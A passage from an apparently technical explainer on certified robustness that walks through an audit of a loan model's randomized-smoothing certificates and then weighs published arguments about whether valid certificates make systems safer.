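1. **Radius.** Changing all 16 columns by 0.2 gives an l2 length of 0.2 × √16 = 0.8. With 1,000 copies, the largest certifiable radius is 2.46σ, or 0.62, so the company can't have certified a single row. It probably compared 0.2 with the l2 radius directly. With 100,000 copies the cap is 0.95, and a new test certifies 340 rows correctly, or 85%.
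2. **System.** The company ran the test in 32-bit arithmetic, but the product runs in 16-bit. Repeating the test on the product leaves 334 rows.
3. **Rounding.** Incomes don't lie on a grid, so the auditor has the system round every column to steps of 0.001 and draw its noise on the same grid. The original and altered rows can each move by 0.002, which raises the required radius to 0.804. This leaves 332 rows.
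4. **Confidence.** With an error of 0.1% per row, there is up to a 33% chance that at least one of the 400 bounds is too high. Dividing the error by 400 lowers the cap to 0.91, which is still enough, and leaves 328 rows, or 82%. The 95% margin is about 4 points.
5. **Size.** One column counts the applicant's children and has a standard deviation of 1.1. The limit of 0.2 allows a change of 0.22 children, so the claim covers no real change to this column.
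6. **Estimate.** To save time, the live system uses a calibrated substitute that allows 5% false approvals. An individual applicant's certificate therefore has no guarantee of its own.
7. **Baseline.** In the test data, 79% of applicants repaid their loans. A model that predicts repayment for everyone has 79% certified accuracy at any radius, which is within the margin of the corrected result.

The company's smoothing theorem was correct throughout. The first and last checks do the most damage, and neither needs access to the model.

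### Whether valid certificates make a system safer

Cullen and colleagues doubt that even valid certificates provide much security. A certified prediction can be wrong, and they point out that an attacker may have altered the input before the system certified it. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) demonstrated this by making large changes to images to produce adversarial examples with "spoofed" certificates.

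How serious this is depends on how far the attacker can move an input. Suppose a system receives an image and certifies it at radius 0.5. If the attacker can move an image by at most 0.5, the original lies inside the certified ball, so the attack did not change the prediction. If the attacker can move it by 3, the original may lie outside the ball, where the certificate does not cover it. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against a bounded attacker.

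For text and tables, the perturbation set may also need to be the reverse of the attacker's changes. If an attacker inserts words, the system must certify the text it receives against deletions, because deleting the inserted words recovers the original. Random deletion suits this case because its certified radius is much larger for deletions than for insertions. Similarly, if applicants overstate their incomes, the system must certify the stated income against lower ones.

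Cullen and colleagues also argue that certificates can help attackers, citing an earlier paper, *Et Tu Certifications* (2023). An attacker who knows the certified radius can skip the region inside it and start searching outside. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This would help against outsiders, but an attacker who has the model can compute the certificate anyway. Even with the certificate, an attacker still needs a change larger than the radius.

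*Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certificates by arguing that formal guarantees offer a way out of the cycle of new defences and new attacks. It adds that, under mild assumptions about the data, there is always a Lipschitz-bounded function that is both perfectly accurate and robust. Cullen and colleagues grant that partial protection is still an improvement, but expect the word "guarantee" to make users neglect other defences. They call for studies of this prediction but offer no measurements. Their concern justifies clearer labels, but not abandoning a defence that removes every attack within a stated limit.

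The objections are stronger outside images, because listeners barely notice volume changes that fall far outside the certified ball, and changing a single word can reverse the correct answer for a text. An attacker may also write the whole text, in which case there is no benign original for the certificate to cover.

Publishing certificates is riskier for tabular data than for images. A photograph's certified radius is usually much smaller than the distance to the nearest successful attack, so it reveals little to an attacker. But for a single decision tree, the exact method finds the nearest row that would get a different answer. If an applicant learns that only an income change of more than $4,000 would reverse a refusal, they know almost exactly how much to misstate their income.
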